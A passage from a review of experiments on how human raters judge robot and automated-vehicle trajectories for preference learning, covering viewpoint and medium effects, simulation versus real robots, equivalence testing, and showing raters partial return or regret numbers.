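| One hits a cyclist | 13 of 20 |
| One takes a longer route | 19 of 21 |
| One stops short of the target | 15 of 21 |
| Both miss the target, one by more | 15 of 21 |

Overall, 124 of 146 votes matched, or 84.9%. In the four pairs with a safety violation, 75 of 83 matched, or about 90%. The result was weaker for the cyclist, where 7 of 20 people chose the option that ran over the cyclist. If all 20 had chosen at random, 13 or more would have avoided the cyclist about 13% of the time.

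Pohl and colleagues suspect that the cyclist was hard to see in the simplified picture. Nobody tested this, for instance by showing the clip again with a bigger cyclist, but the other explanations are less convincing. It is unlikely that a third of the participants object to hitting pedestrians but don't mind hitting cyclists. A preference for short routes doesn't explain the votes either, because the path through the cyclist was longer (79 units against 72). The colliding path might have looked simpler, and some people seemed to prefer a straighter route in the other pairs.

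If the researchers are right, even a collision can be hard to see when the display doesn't make it obvious. A top-down view that works well for a car can fail for an object only a few pixels wide.

The survey can't show that people put safety ahead of progress. The safer trajectory never ended further from the target in any of the seven pairs, so a rule that put reaching the target first would have matched the same 124 votes. The survey also provides no evidence about speed or timing, because the other road users stood still and the car moved across a grid in steps, without realistic speeds or braking.

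### What raters of robot navigation respond to

*Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of robot navigation with summary statistics from the recorded motion. The researchers recorded a wheeled robot moving among people in a laboratory at up to 0.6 metres per second, in eight situations such as passing someone in a corridor or meeting someone round a blind corner. They recorded three runs of each situation with different settings, then showed 70 people top-down animations of the 24 runs.

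Participants rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how well it adjusted its path in advance to avoid collisions. They didn't rate how safe it was. The question about avoiding collisions comes closest to measuring safety, but a robot can adjust its path early and still pass too close.

Their ratings differed significantly between the three runs in every situation, so people could tell the settings apart. Of the eleven statistics the researchers compared with the ratings, those most strongly related included the average distance to the nearest person, the share of time the robot spent very close to someone (in their "intimate space") and the time it took to reach its goal. Average speed was related only to the rating for avoiding collisions. Smoothness ratings were related to the time to the goal but not to how much the robot turned, although the researchers had expected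 that link.

Distance probably did well because a top-down animation shows it clearly. Time to collision was not one of the eleven, so we don't know how distance would have compared with it. The robot's low top speed also kept differences in closing speed small.

Trepella and colleagues also looked for a set of statistics that could replace a survey. They sorted the runs into two groups by their ratings, sorted them again by their statistics, and measured how well the two groupings matched on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. With all eleven statistics, the match was −0.04. They then tried all 2,047 possible combinations of the statistics, and the best one reached 0.54.

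That second figure deserves little weight because, with only 24 runs, the best of 2,047 combinations is likely to look good by luck, and the researchers did not test it on new runs. The failure of the full set is not conclusive either. The researchers rescaled each statistic within a situation, so that the best of the three runs always scored 1, but they did not rescale the ratings in the same way. If people disliked all three runs in a situation, the ratings would all be low, but the best run on each statistic would still score 1.

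### Guessing what happens next

A recording of real driving offers another check, because the researchers know how the clip ends. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, collected 277 clips that people had posted online of their cars driving themselves. Each showed what the researchers call a micro accident. Most were not crashes:

| Event | Share of clips |
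|---|---|
| Risky or wrong lane change, or wrong turn at a fork | 43% |
| Drifting within the lane or across the line | 31% |
| Emergency braking | 20% |
| Breaking a traffic rule | 7% |

The researchers picked 40 clips at random and made a second version of each that stopped 0.4 seconds before the event. They chose 0.4 seconds as the time a driver needs to perceive a risk and judge it. Each online participant watched a single clip and rated its riskiness from 1 to 7. The average was 4.01 for the shortened clips and 4.61 for the full ones.

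People rated the driving as riskier once they had seen it go wrong, but only by 0.6 points. They may have already sensed most of the risk, or a question about risk may draw answers near the middle of the scale whatever the clip shows. Telling these explanations apart would have required clips of uneventful driving, which the researchers deliberately left out of the collection.

A more telling result is that 61 of the 189 people who saw a shortened clip, or 32%, said they expected something to happen. The true share may be lower, because one reason for rejecting a rating was a wrong answer about the weather and the road, and among viewers of the shortened clips, only those who expected nothing had to answer that question. The plan was to get six ratings for each version of a clip, or 240 for the shortened clips, so the researchers rejected 51 of these, compared with only 8 for the full clips.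 If all 51 came from people who expected nothing, the share would be 25%.

It is also unclear how many people could have done better. A car that suddenly swerves out of its lane may give no warning, so the right answer 0.4 seconds earlier would be that nothing seems wrong. The study also had no uneventful clips, so it couldn't measure how often people expect an incident when none follows. If 32% of people would expect an incident in any clip of automated driving, the 61 who expected one here had no special insight. The study therefore shows that people usually don't predict these incidents, but not that they overlooked a visible warning.

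Xiang and colleagues also asked viewers of the shortened clips how likely an incident was and how dangerous it would be. They used both answers to predict the overall risk rating:

risk = 0.770 × danger + 0.299 × likelihood

All three quantities are in standard deviations from their averages. If an incident in a clip seems one standard deviation more likely than average but one standard deviation milder, the clip's predicted risk is 0.299 − 0.770, or about −0.47, so people see it as less risky than average. If the incident seems one standard deviation less likely but one standard deviation more severe, the predicted risk is about +0.47.

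The researchers call this a misjudgement, since drivers may ignore frequent small problems that lead to worse ones, but their data don't establish that. Many people would accept several scratched bumpers to avoid one death, and weighting severity heavily is then correct. It would be a mistake only if people's weights differed from the actual harm, and the researchers couldn't check this because they had only participants' opinions of how likely and how dangerous an incident would be. In preference comparisons, raters could prefer a vehicle that often makes small errors to one that occasionally looks alarming, even if the small errors do more harm in total.

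### When one person misreads a scene

Average ratings can hide a rater who sees something quite different from everyone else. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) describes a rater who mistook some collisions in a driving simulator for near misses and thought them acceptable for the sake of keeping up speed.

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes the experiment, in which ten people who were new to the simulator each answered 150 preference comparisons about a car sharing a road with another car, shown in two dimensions. The researchers told them the goal was safe and efficient driving. A program then worked out how much each person cared about staying in lane, speed, driving straight and avoiding the other car.

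Eight of the ten people had similar preferences. The other two were the person who saw near misses and a person who preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The program was less certain about what these two wanted. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), which first reported the experiment, suggested that such preferences might correspond to a more aggressive driving style.

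That is a fair description of someone who would rather hit a car than leave the road, but a poor one of the other person. Someone who accepts a near miss might well object to a collision if they knew it was one. The program couldn't tell the two people apart because it received only their choices. The simulator had the positions of both cars, so it could have marked each collision on the screen.

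One case among ten people is too little data to estimate how common such errors are. The pairs were also probably harder to judge than average, because the program tended to select comparisons whose answers it couldn't predict. But the experiment shows that the difference between a near miss and a hit, which matters more than almost any other in driving, is not always clear from a simple animation.

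People can also misjudge how a drive compares with their own driving. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) had 15 students drive a simulated route with a steering wheel and pedals. In a later session, the students sat at the same screen as passengers while the car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's, and their own. Nobody told them one of the styles was theirs.

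The researchers disguised each student's own driving style by changing the scenery and smoothing out wobbles in the steering, but they kept the distances to other cars. Depending on the stretch of road, between 46% and 67% of students failed to pick out their own style, compared with about 75% if they had guessed among the four styles. The researchers also scored how defensive each style was, using properties such as following distance and speed at junctions. The correlation between the scores of the style students thought was theirs and their actual style was 0.40.

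Students mostly preferred the style they believed was their own, with a correlation of 0.86. On average, they preferred a more defensive style than the one they had driven in. One student, watching a replay of their own lane change, said "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

This has at least two possible explanations. The students may have misjudged distances and speeds on the screen, which gave them no sense of acceleration. Or they may have seen the drive accurately but been wrong about how they themselves drive. Basu and colleagues can't tell these apart, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about judging safety. But it is a reason to distrust raters who explain a choice by saying that the car drove as they would have.

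### Obvious cases and close cases

Raters do well when one trajectory contains a visible violation and the other doesn't. Whether they can rank two trajectories that both avoid a collision, but with different margins, is a separate question that few of these experiments address:

| Study | What raters had to tell apart | Obvious or close? |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Different gaps, speeds and braking | Gaps mostly obvious, braking closer |
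| Birchler and colleagues | Staying in lane or leaving it, often with a crash | Mostly obvious |
| Pohl and colleagues | A violation or none, in four of seven pairs | Obvious, if the display shows it |
| Trepella and colleagues | Three settings of the same robot | Fairly close, but not about safety |
| Xiang and colleagues | Whether an incident was about to happen | Close, but with no safe clips to compare |
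| Bıyık | Pairs that a program found hard to predict | Some close, but with no count of errors |
| Basu and colleagues | Four driving styles | Fairly close, but about recognising a style |

Averaging makes raters look better at close cases than they are individually. Suppose two clips differ by 0.4 points in their true average rating on a ten-point scale, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points around each average. With 250 ratings of each clip, the averages would usually be in the right order, and the difference would be statistically significant more often than not. But a single person who rated both clips would rate the more dangerous one higher only about 56% of the time, if the errors in the two ratings were independent.

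A 56% majority is enough to learn from if there are many answers, but adding raters doesn't help if the difference isn't visible in the clip.

A test of close cases would need pairs of scenes that differ in only one property, with a known answer to which is more dangerous. The scenes that He and colleagues built include suitable pairs. In one pair, the car ahead is 15 metres away at the same speed, but brakes at 5 metres per second squared in one scene and at 8 in the other. If the car behind didn't react, the gap would close after 2.4 seconds in the first scene and 1.9 in the second. Participants rated such scenes one at a time, in random order. Showing the two side by side and asking which is more dangerous would reveal how often raters notice the half-second difference.

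## Does the viewpoint or the medium change what people prefer?

Camera position may affect whether raters notice a half-second difference in time to collision, as may watching on a monitor, through a headset or in person. For preference comparisons, a change of view matters most if it changes which trajectory people choose. If it makes every trajectory look equally worse, the choices stay the same under the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two scores.

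### The same pairs in a headset and on a screen

De Heuvel and colleagues ran the most direct test. Each of their 31 participants judged the same 25 pairs three times: in virtual reality, as a top-down video and as a first-person video. In virtual reality, participants stood where the simulated person stood. The first-person video showed the view from the same spot, and the camera turned to follow the robot. The top-down video showed the whole route, with a wooden mannequin in the person's place. The order of the three interfaces and the order of the pairs within each were random.

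| Interfaces compared | Same choice in both | Standard deviation between participants |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality and top-down video | 69.2% | 9.6 points |
| Virtual reality and first-person video | 68.6% | 11.8 points |
| Top-down and first-person video | 67.0% | 14.2 points |

Flipping a coin would give 50%. On average, then, people changed about 8 of their 25 choices when the interface changed.

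Participants felt more confident in their judgements in virtual reality than with either video, and about four in five ranked it the most useful interface. The experiment didn't test whether their choices were more accurate in virtual reality, because it had no right answers to compare them with. Participants also found the headset more fun, which may have affected these ratings.

### Interface effect or ordinary inconsistency?

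De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change between interfaces, so researchers should use one interface throughout. The advice is sensible, but the agreement figures don't establish that the interface changed people's preferences. Nobody judged the same pair twice in the same interface, so we don't know how often people would have contradicted themselves without switching.

If a rater picks one trajectory of a pair with probability p every time, whatever the interface, the chance of making the same choice twice is

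agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 81%, agreement is 69%, so fairly ordinary inconsistency could explain the whole result. In the invented corridor example, where the rater chose the wide pass 73% of the time, agreement would be only 61% even if the interface stayed the same.

The pattern of agreement doesn't point to an interface effect either. Virtual reality and the top-down video differ in both medium and viewpoint, while the other two pairs each differ mainly in one. If both differences mattered and their effects added up, that pair should have agreed least. It agreed most, although the three figures are too close to rank with confidence.

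The researchers also point to the variation between participants. Each participant judged only 25 pairs, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points, which is nearly all of the variation between virtual reality and the top-down video. The standard deviation between the two videos was 14 points, which is harder to explain by chance, so some people may have been more sensitive than others to the change of viewpoint.

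An earlier navigation dataset suggests that raters can be much more consistent than 69%. For *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people each scored 200 duplicate samples. On one of the two questions, their self-consistency was "almost perfect", which conventionally means a kappa above 0.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With two equally likely options, 69% agreement is a kappa of only 0.38. If de Heuvel's participants were as consistent as those four, the interface had a large effect. But scoring scenes one at a time is probably an easier test of consistency than choosing between two reasonable routes, and this version of kappa gives partial credit for close scores.

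The lack of repeat ratings is also a problem outside robotics. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that in widely used preference datasets for language models, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

### Which way the choices moved

The direction of the changes is better evidence of an interface effect. When a person's choices differed, they tended to prefer shorter, straighter paths on screen and accept wider detours in virtual reality. The paths they chose on screen also sometimes took the robot closer to the person.

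Random inconsistency wouldn't produce such a lean. Here is an invented rater who judges 100 pairs and chooses the wider path 81% of the time in virtual reality:

| How often the rater chooses the wider path on screen | Same choice in both | Wide in virtual reality, narrow on screen | Narrow in virtual reality, wide on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (no interface effect) | 69 | 15 | 15 |
| 70% | 62 | 24 | 13 |

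If the interface has no effect, as many choices switch one way as the other. An 11-point shift lowers agreement by only 7 points, but makes switches in one direction nearly twice as common as switches in the other.

De Heuvel and colleagues didn't test whether the lean was statistically significant, because they hadn't controlled how the two trajectories in a pair differed. That is a good reason not to say which property people responded to, since a wider path is usually also longer and further from the person, but a weaker reason not to test whether there was any lean at all. Without that test, the lean is only suggestive.

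People seem to have accepted closer passes when viewing the robot from above than in virtual reality, even though the gap is easiest to see from above. If this difference is real, a clear view of the gap doesn't necessarily make people want a larger one. Perhaps a detour that seems considerate to someone standing in the room looks wasteful from above.

### What the robots learned from each interface

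The researchers then trained one robot on the choices from each interface, and another without any preference data. They tested all four in simulation, averaging over 1,000 runs in random scenes:

| | Virtual reality | Top-down video | First-person video | No preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the person | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.25 m |
| Collision rate | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
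| Path length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Travel time | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s | 9.8 s |
| Area under the path (smaller means straighter) | 2.2 m² | 1.8 m² | 3.4 m² | 2.1 m² |

Two of the robots behaved in line with the raters' choices. The one trained on choices made in virtual reality kept furthest from the person. The one trained on choices made from top-down video drove the straightest and passed 5 centimetres closer to the person than the robot trained without rater input.

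People watching first-person video tended to choose shorter and straighter paths than they chose in virtual reality, but the robot trained on their choices took the longest and most roundabout routes of all. Something other than this tendency must have contributed, and chance variation in training is one possibility. Reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different behaviour from the same data when it starts from different random numbers, and the researchers report only one robot per interface. Differences of 5 or 10 centimetres could have arisen in the same way.

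The collision rates are even weaker evidence. The largest gap, between 5.8% and 4.9%, is 9 crashes in 1,000 runs, and the standard error of that difference is about 1 percentage point. The gap could easily be chance, though De Heuvel and colleagues describe the robot trained on first-person video as prioritising safety. The rates also don't distinguish between hitting a box and hitting the person. Raters had seen no clips with collisions, so any effect their preferences had on the rates was indirect, through the routes they liked.

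The researchers also conclude that the robot trained on virtual reality had the best balance between efficiency and safety. They base this on its average clearance, which was 8 centimetres larger than the untrained robot's, but we can't tell from an average how often either robot passed very close.

### Seen from above or from close by

Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Point of View*, kept the robot's trajectory the same and changed the viewer's viewpoint. Their 24 participants wore a headset and watched a robot drive between two groups of three pedestrians walking towards each other. They saw the scene from above, as the pedestrian nearest the robot's path, or as the one furthest from it. The robot passed 0.95 metres from the nearest pedestrian and 2.53 metres from the furthest.

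The robot followed either a path from a classical planner or a path from a learned program that changed lane earlier. In a third version, it followed the learned path but slowed down and nodded at the viewer. After each run, participants rated the robot from 1 to 7 on disturbance (scary, creepy, uncanny, weird) and sociability (warm, trustworthy, likeable, friendly).

| Average rating | From above | Furthest pedestrian | Nearest pedestrian |
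|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance, classical path | 2.39 | 2.29 | 2.80 |
| Disturbance, learned path | 2.31 | 1.92 | 2.51 |
| Disturbance, learned path with nod | 2.07 | 2.47 | 2.91 |
| Sociability, classical path | 3.90 | 3.96 | 3.15 |
| Sociability, learned path | 3.99 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Sociability, learned path with nod | 3.99 | 4.71 | 4.48 |

Across the three versions, people found the robot more disturbing when they saw it from the nearest pedestrian's position than from above (p = 0.036). Sociability ratings did not differ significantly between the two views (p = 0.21).

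Viewpoint appears to affect ratings of sociability as well as disturbance. Without the nod, the two views differ by 0.62 points for sociability and 0.31 for disturbance. The nod made the robot seem much more sociable from close by but had no effect from above, which offset the lower sociability of the plain paths when seen from close by. The researchers did not report a separate test of viewpoint for the plain paths.

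Average disturbance was almost the same from above (2.26) as from the furthest pedestrian's position (2.23), so a first-person view alone isn't enough to make the robot disturbing. Someone who rates a top-down clip may therefore judge the robot roughly as a bystander two and a half metres away would, and miss the discomfort of the person it nearly brushes past.

Raters scored the learned path higher than the classical one on both scales from all three positions, so the ratings don't show that a change of view would reverse a preference between the two plain paths. The margin did vary with position. For sociability, it was 0.09 points from above and 0.35 from close by. If choices followed these ratings, raters watching from above would split more evenly between the two paths, and researchers would need more answers to detect the same preference.

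The nod is a possible exception. It lowered average disturbance when seen from above and raised it when seen from close by, so people could prefer different robots depending on the view. But the increase from close by was not significant (p = 0.41), and 24 people are too few to tell whether this happens.

The plain trajectories were identical, so measured safety was the same from every position. The experiment is about perceived comfort, and calling a robot "creepy" or "weird" may have little to do with the risk of being hit.

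### Judging on someone else's behalf

Some researchers ask people watching from above to imagine being the person near the robot. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works. Sixty people in virtual reality followed a robot through a warehouse, and the simulation paused now and then so that they could rate the robot's competence from 1 to 5. The researchers made the robot sometimes spin on the spot or drive the wrong way so that participants would also see poor performance.

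The researchers then recruited 100 online observers to guess the followers' ratings at 120 of these moments, with a small bonus for each correct guess. Observers who saw eight seconds of movement on a top-down plot guessed the exact rating about 40% of the time, compared with 21% for random guessing. Their guesses were off by 1.03 points on average. Observers who saw only a rendering of the follower's face guessed the exact rating 19% of the time, which is no better than random guessing.

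Observers were better at separating low ratings from the rest, with an F1 score of 0.69 (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect). That may be enough to find a robot's worst moments, but not to choose between two decent trajectories.

Two followers wouldn't always agree about the same moment, and the 40% would be easier to interpret if we knew how often they would. Still, the movement data allowed better guesses than the observers made, since a computer program matched 52% from the same kind of data. The program had an advantage, though, because the researchers had trained it on other ratings by the same followers.

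In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) used the same recordings to build a model that predicts from a robot's movement whether the follower will find it competent. When the model predicts a low rating, it suggests a different movement. To test these suggestions, they showed 80 online observers top-down clips of the original and altered movements and asked how competent the follower would have found the robot. Half saw scenes where the model had correctly predicted a low rating, and the other half saw scenes where its prediction of a low rating was wrong.

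| Scenes | Follower's own rating | Observers' average, original | Observers' average, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model correctly predicted a low rating | 1 to 3 | 1.96 | 3.59 |
| Model wrongly predicted a low rating | 4 or 5 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

In the second set, every follower had rated the robot at least 4, but observers estimated the followers' ratings at 2.69. Diehl and colleagues suggest that the model had found additional cases where an average user might want the robot to move differently. The observers and the model may instead have made the same mistake, because both judged from positions on a map without the follower's experience.

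Knowing the robot's destination may also have affected observers' preferences. The clips showed the destination as a green rectangle, while followers didn't know it in advance and had to find a red cross on the warehouse floor. A robot that turned away from its goal would immediately look wrong to an observer, but a follower might have kept following it. Nobody tested this explanation.

The gap of at least 1.3 points is not a fair estimate of the usual difference between observers and followers. The researchers chose these scenes because the model had got them wrong, which favours scenes where movement on a map is misleading. The labels on the two rating scales also differed slightly.

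No follower experienced the altered movements, so the improvement was only in the observers' guesses. In one of the 20 scenes, the altered robot headed towards a wall because the model did not account for walls or pedestrians. A robot that drives straight towards its goal can look competent on a map, and a rater viewing the map may have trouble telling how it would feel to follow the robot, let alone whether it would be safe.

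### Simulation, video and the real robot

Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024) compared real and on-screen encounters with a robot in *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*. They divided 160 people into four equal groups. One group met a wheeled robot in a laboratory, and another controlled a figure in a simulated copy of the room. The other two groups watched silent first-person recordings of these encounters. In one task, people followed the robot round a set of obstacles. In the other, it led them to pictures and asked them to count objects.

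The effect of video depended on the task. In the task that involved following, people who watched the real robot on video rated it more competent than people who met it did (5.05 against 4.65 out of 7). In the picture task, people who took part in an encounter, real or simulated, gave higher ratings than those who watched one (5.56 against 5.20). Researchers therefore can't correct for video by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

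The evidence is more favourable for interactive simulation. Tsoi and colleagues found no significant difference in ratings of competence or discomfort between people who met the real robot and people who interacted with the simulated one. They therefore recommend interactive simulation over video, but warn that neither always reproduces what people think of a real robot. People in the simulation credited the robot with more social understanding than those who met it, and simulated encounters took more effort.

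The experiment could have missed sizeable differences in discomfort. Average ratings were only around 2 out of 7, which left little room for a less discomforting medium to lower them. Based on the published standard errors in the picture task, a comparison with 40 people per group would reliably detect a difference of about half a point, but not a smaller one. The groups were also recruited from different places, with local people meeting the robot and online workers doing everything else.

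Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) are more confident about video. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* states that for simple tasks, video produces feedback similar to that from meeting the robot, citing a 2006 experiment by Woods and colleagues on robots approaching people and a 2025 meta-analysis. They relied on this when they showed videos to 10 adults with paralysis and asked how fast an assistive robot should move and how much distance it should keep.

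*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) gives a more cautious account of the recent meta-analyses, describing the differences as subtle and dependent on context. It adds that video often leaves out motor noise and the feeling of a machine's presence. The average difference across many studies could also be small because video raises ratings in some tasks and lowers them in others, as it did for Tsoi's robot.

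### When "no significant difference" means no difference

In *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024), Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich set out to show that a simulation can replace a laboratory. Twenty-nine people assembled blocks with a robot arm, some at a real workbench and others in a web browser. The researchers matched the two settings closely, using a traffic light to slow people down so that the relative speed of human and robot was the same in both.

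Both groups used the same strategies for ordering the blocks. Their answers did not differ significantly on any of the six questions about trust and perceived safety, although "The way the robot moved made me uncomfortable" came close (p = 0.07). The lack of significant differences surprised the researchers, because a robot shown in a browser can't physically hurt anyone. They suggest that touching and moving the arm beforehand may have made the laboratory group less afraid of it.

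A p-value above 0.05 means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. With about 15 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. With a difference that large, a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random person from the other group more than three-quarters of the time. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, but they conclude that simulation is a valid way to observe how people make assembly decisions. That conclusion is more reasonable for the order in which people place blocks than for how safe they feel next to the arm.

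*Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) tested a robot that gave people spoken instructions for a task with wires and a lamp. Helpfulness averaged 4.60 in person and 4.21 in an earlier online version (p = 0.37), which the researchers take as a sign that the robot's value carried over. However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the ratings were equivalent. Ratings of trust and competence were lower in person (4.87) than online (5.74, p = 0.037), which is evidence against treating the two settings as interchangeable. Birchler and colleagues found no significant difference between safety ratings of simulated drives viewed on a monitor and in a headset, but this doesn't establish equivalence either.

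To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance on a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter. They then run two one-sided tests, which amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. The sociability ratings collected by Agrawal and colleagues show how much depends on the margin. These intervals follow from their published averages and test statistics:

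| Views compared | Difference in sociability | 90% interval | p-value | Margin of 0.5 | Margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From above and nearest pedestrian | 0.25 | −0.04 to 0.54 | 0.21 | Not shown to be equivalent | Equivalent |
| Furthest and nearest pedestrian | 0.51 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 0.0006 | Not shown to be equivalent | Equivalent |

If a difference of half a point matters, the data show neither a difference nor equivalence between the top-down view and the nearest pedestrian's view. If only a full point matters, both comparisons show equivalence, including the one with a highly significant difference, because a statistically significant difference can still be smaller than a full point.

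Equivalence tests also need more people than most of these experiments had. If the true difference between two separate groups is zero, researchers need about 70 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the groups differ by less than half a standard deviation.

Hümmer and colleagues didn't run such a test because they knew of no sound way to choose the margin for their questionnaires. For preference comparisons, a more natural basis for the margin is how often people repeat their own choices. Researchers could measure this by showing some pairs twice in the same interface, and decide beforehand how far agreement between interfaces may fall below it. De Heuvel's participants showed 69% agreement between virtual reality and the top-down video. The change of interface hardly mattered if they would have repeated 72% of their choices within virtual reality, but it mattered a great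 deal if they would have repeated 90%.

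## What happens when raters are shown numbers about each trajectory?

Besides choosing a better camera angle, researchers can give raters a number for a property that is hard to perceive. If a simulator has calculated that a robot came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, they can print "shortest time to collision: 1.5 s" under the clip. The number is the same whether raters watch from above, from the side or in a headset, but it is less clear what they would do with it.

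A brief search of arXiv found no experiment that tested whether showing speed, stops or time to collision next to clips of robots or vehicles changes people's choices. One may exist elsewhere, for example in journals on driving.

Researchers could easily run this experiment by reusing the earlier example of two robots that drive up to a standing person, in which robot A has the higher mean speed but robot B comes closer to a collision. One group would watch only the clips, a second would watch them with the mean speeds, and a third would watch them with the shortest times to collision. If raters rely heavily on whatever number they see, the second group should choose B more often and the third should choose A more often. With one choice per person, about 60 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 75% in the share choosing a given robot. Detecting a shift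 from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 per group.

Some studies come close to testing the effect of showing raters numbers. Trepella and colleagues had eleven statistics for each run of their robot, but used them to check the ratings afterwards instead of showing them to raters. Merker and colleagues asked people questions about a robot arm with and without a request to focus on a named property. The robot's estimate of what people wanted was significantly better with the request, but the request didn't give any numerical values.

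The best evidence comes from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who randomly assigned whether participants saw the numbers. The participants judged a van in a grid-based delivery game, so the results may not apply to robots.

### Partial return and regret

The van moves one square at a time. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin on the square adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. Participants compared segments, short pieces of a trajectory that were usually three moves long.

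Partial return is the reward collected within the segment, and regret is the shortfall from the best decisions. In a game without chance events:

regret = best possible total from the start − (partial return + best possible total from where the segment ends)

Suppose the van is six moves from its destination, and the best route starts with three squares of brick. In segment A, the van drives three squares in the wrong direction on ordinary road. In segment B, it crosses the brick.

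| | Partial return | Best possible afterwards | Best possible total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A (wrong way, ordinary road) | −3 | 39 | 36 | 6 |
| Segment B (right way, brick) | −6 | 48 | 42 | 0 |

A has the better partial return, because ordinary road carries a smaller penalty than brick. B has the lower regret, because the van in A has to drive all the way back. With partial return as the score, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 95% chance that a rater picks A. With regret as the score, sign reversed, the chance is 0.2%. A program that uses the wrong score will therefore produce a badly wrong interpretation of the rater's choice.

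The distinction matters for safety whenever a clip ends early. Suppose a clip shows a car heading for a pedestrian, too fast to stop, and ends a second before the impact. The partial return doesn't include the collision because it hasn't happened yet, but the regret does because even the best possible outcome from the last frame onwards is terrible.

In games with chance events, a good decision can turn out badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore distinguish regret from the change in expected return, which is what the van collected plus the change in its prospects. They use a lottery to illustrate the difference between decisions and outcomes. Partial return is higher for winning than for losing, but buying the ticket was a poor decision even if it wins, and regret reflects this.

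Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that in earlier work from 2022, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. They tried to get people to choose in line with a given formula, instead of looking for one that already describes how people choose.

### Choices with and without the numbers

In the first experiment, online workers learned the rules by driving the van themselves. While practising, they all saw both partial return, labelled "score", and regret, labelled "opportunity cost". Each worker then judged 35 to 50 pairs of segments by answering "Which shows better behavior?"

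While judging, 39 people saw each segment's score and the items that made up that score. Another 43 saw the opportunity cost and the two totals used to calculate it. The remaining 42 saw only the pictures. Nobody was told to use the numbers.

| How often people picked the segment with... | People who saw no numbers | People who saw that number |
|---|---|---|
| The higher score | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| The lower opportunity cost | 55.9% | 75.8% |

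The researchers also calculated how probable each choice was under the Bradley–Terry formula, given the rules of the game. Choices fitted partial return better when people had seen the score, and fitted regret better when people had seen the opportunity cost (p < 0.01 for both).

The numbers seem to have changed how people used the rules, since each group fitted the formula behind its own number best. If the numbers had simply reminded people of the rules, the group with the best reminder should have fitted both formulas best.

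The groups also didn't judge the same pairs, which is a more serious problem. The researchers collected the choices in two rounds. In every second-round pair, one van reached the destination or hit a sheep within two moves while the other kept driving. Most of these choices are easy, and both numbers should usually predict them correctly. Second-round pairs made up 46% of the choices in the score group and 41% in the opportunity-cost group, but only 21% in the group without numbers.

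The difference in pairs could explain much of the effect, but probably not all of it. Suppose people always chose the higher score in the easy pairs. To reach 48.6% overall, the group without numbers must then have chosen the higher score in 35% of the other pairs. If the score group had behaved the same way, its larger share of easy pairs would have given 0.46 × 100% + 0.54 × 35%, or about 65%, but the actual figure was 75%. For opportunity cost, the same calculation gives 67%, against an actual 76%. That leaves at least 9 or 10 percentage points to attribute to the displayed numbers, provided the pairs within each round were equally hard for all the groups.

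The tests also treated each person's choices as independent of one another. This matters less here than in the later experiments because the first round alone had around 40 people per group.

### Rewards learned from these choices

The researchers then split the choices into training sets, fitted a reward function to each set and worked out the best driving under it. They rated this driving by the real rules of the game:

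rating = (average score − average score of random driving) / (best possible average score − average score of random driving)

Random driving gets 0 and perfect driving gets 1. They counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

When the program assumed partial return, raters' choices led to near-optimal driving more often if the raters had seen the score, except with the largest training sets, where both kinds of choices did equally well. Showing opportunity cost had a similar benefit when the program assumed regret.

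This helps someone who has to choose a formula before collecting the data. But the researchers needed the true reward function to calculate the numbers, and anyone who already has that function doesn't need to learn it from raters. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

### Training people to use a number

In the next experiment, the screen no longer showed the numbers, and some participants learned to calculate them instead. Ten learned to calculate partial return, and ten learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which ranks two segments from the same starting point exactly as regret does. Another ten learned only the rules of the game. Each person then judged 50 pairs from the same set of 500, so this time the groups were comparable.

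In training, people saw a worked example and then judged six practice pairs, with feedback on each answer. The researchers next told them which ways of choosing to avoid. For example, people learning partial return were told to ignore whether the van looked likely to do well later. After that, people judged six more pairs with feedback.

The researchers also changed the question in the main task. They asked people trained on partial return which path had "the highest score so far", but asked the control group which path they preferred. The experiment therefore tests the combined effect of the training and a very direct question. It tests whether people can follow a rule more than whether training changes what they would choose freely.

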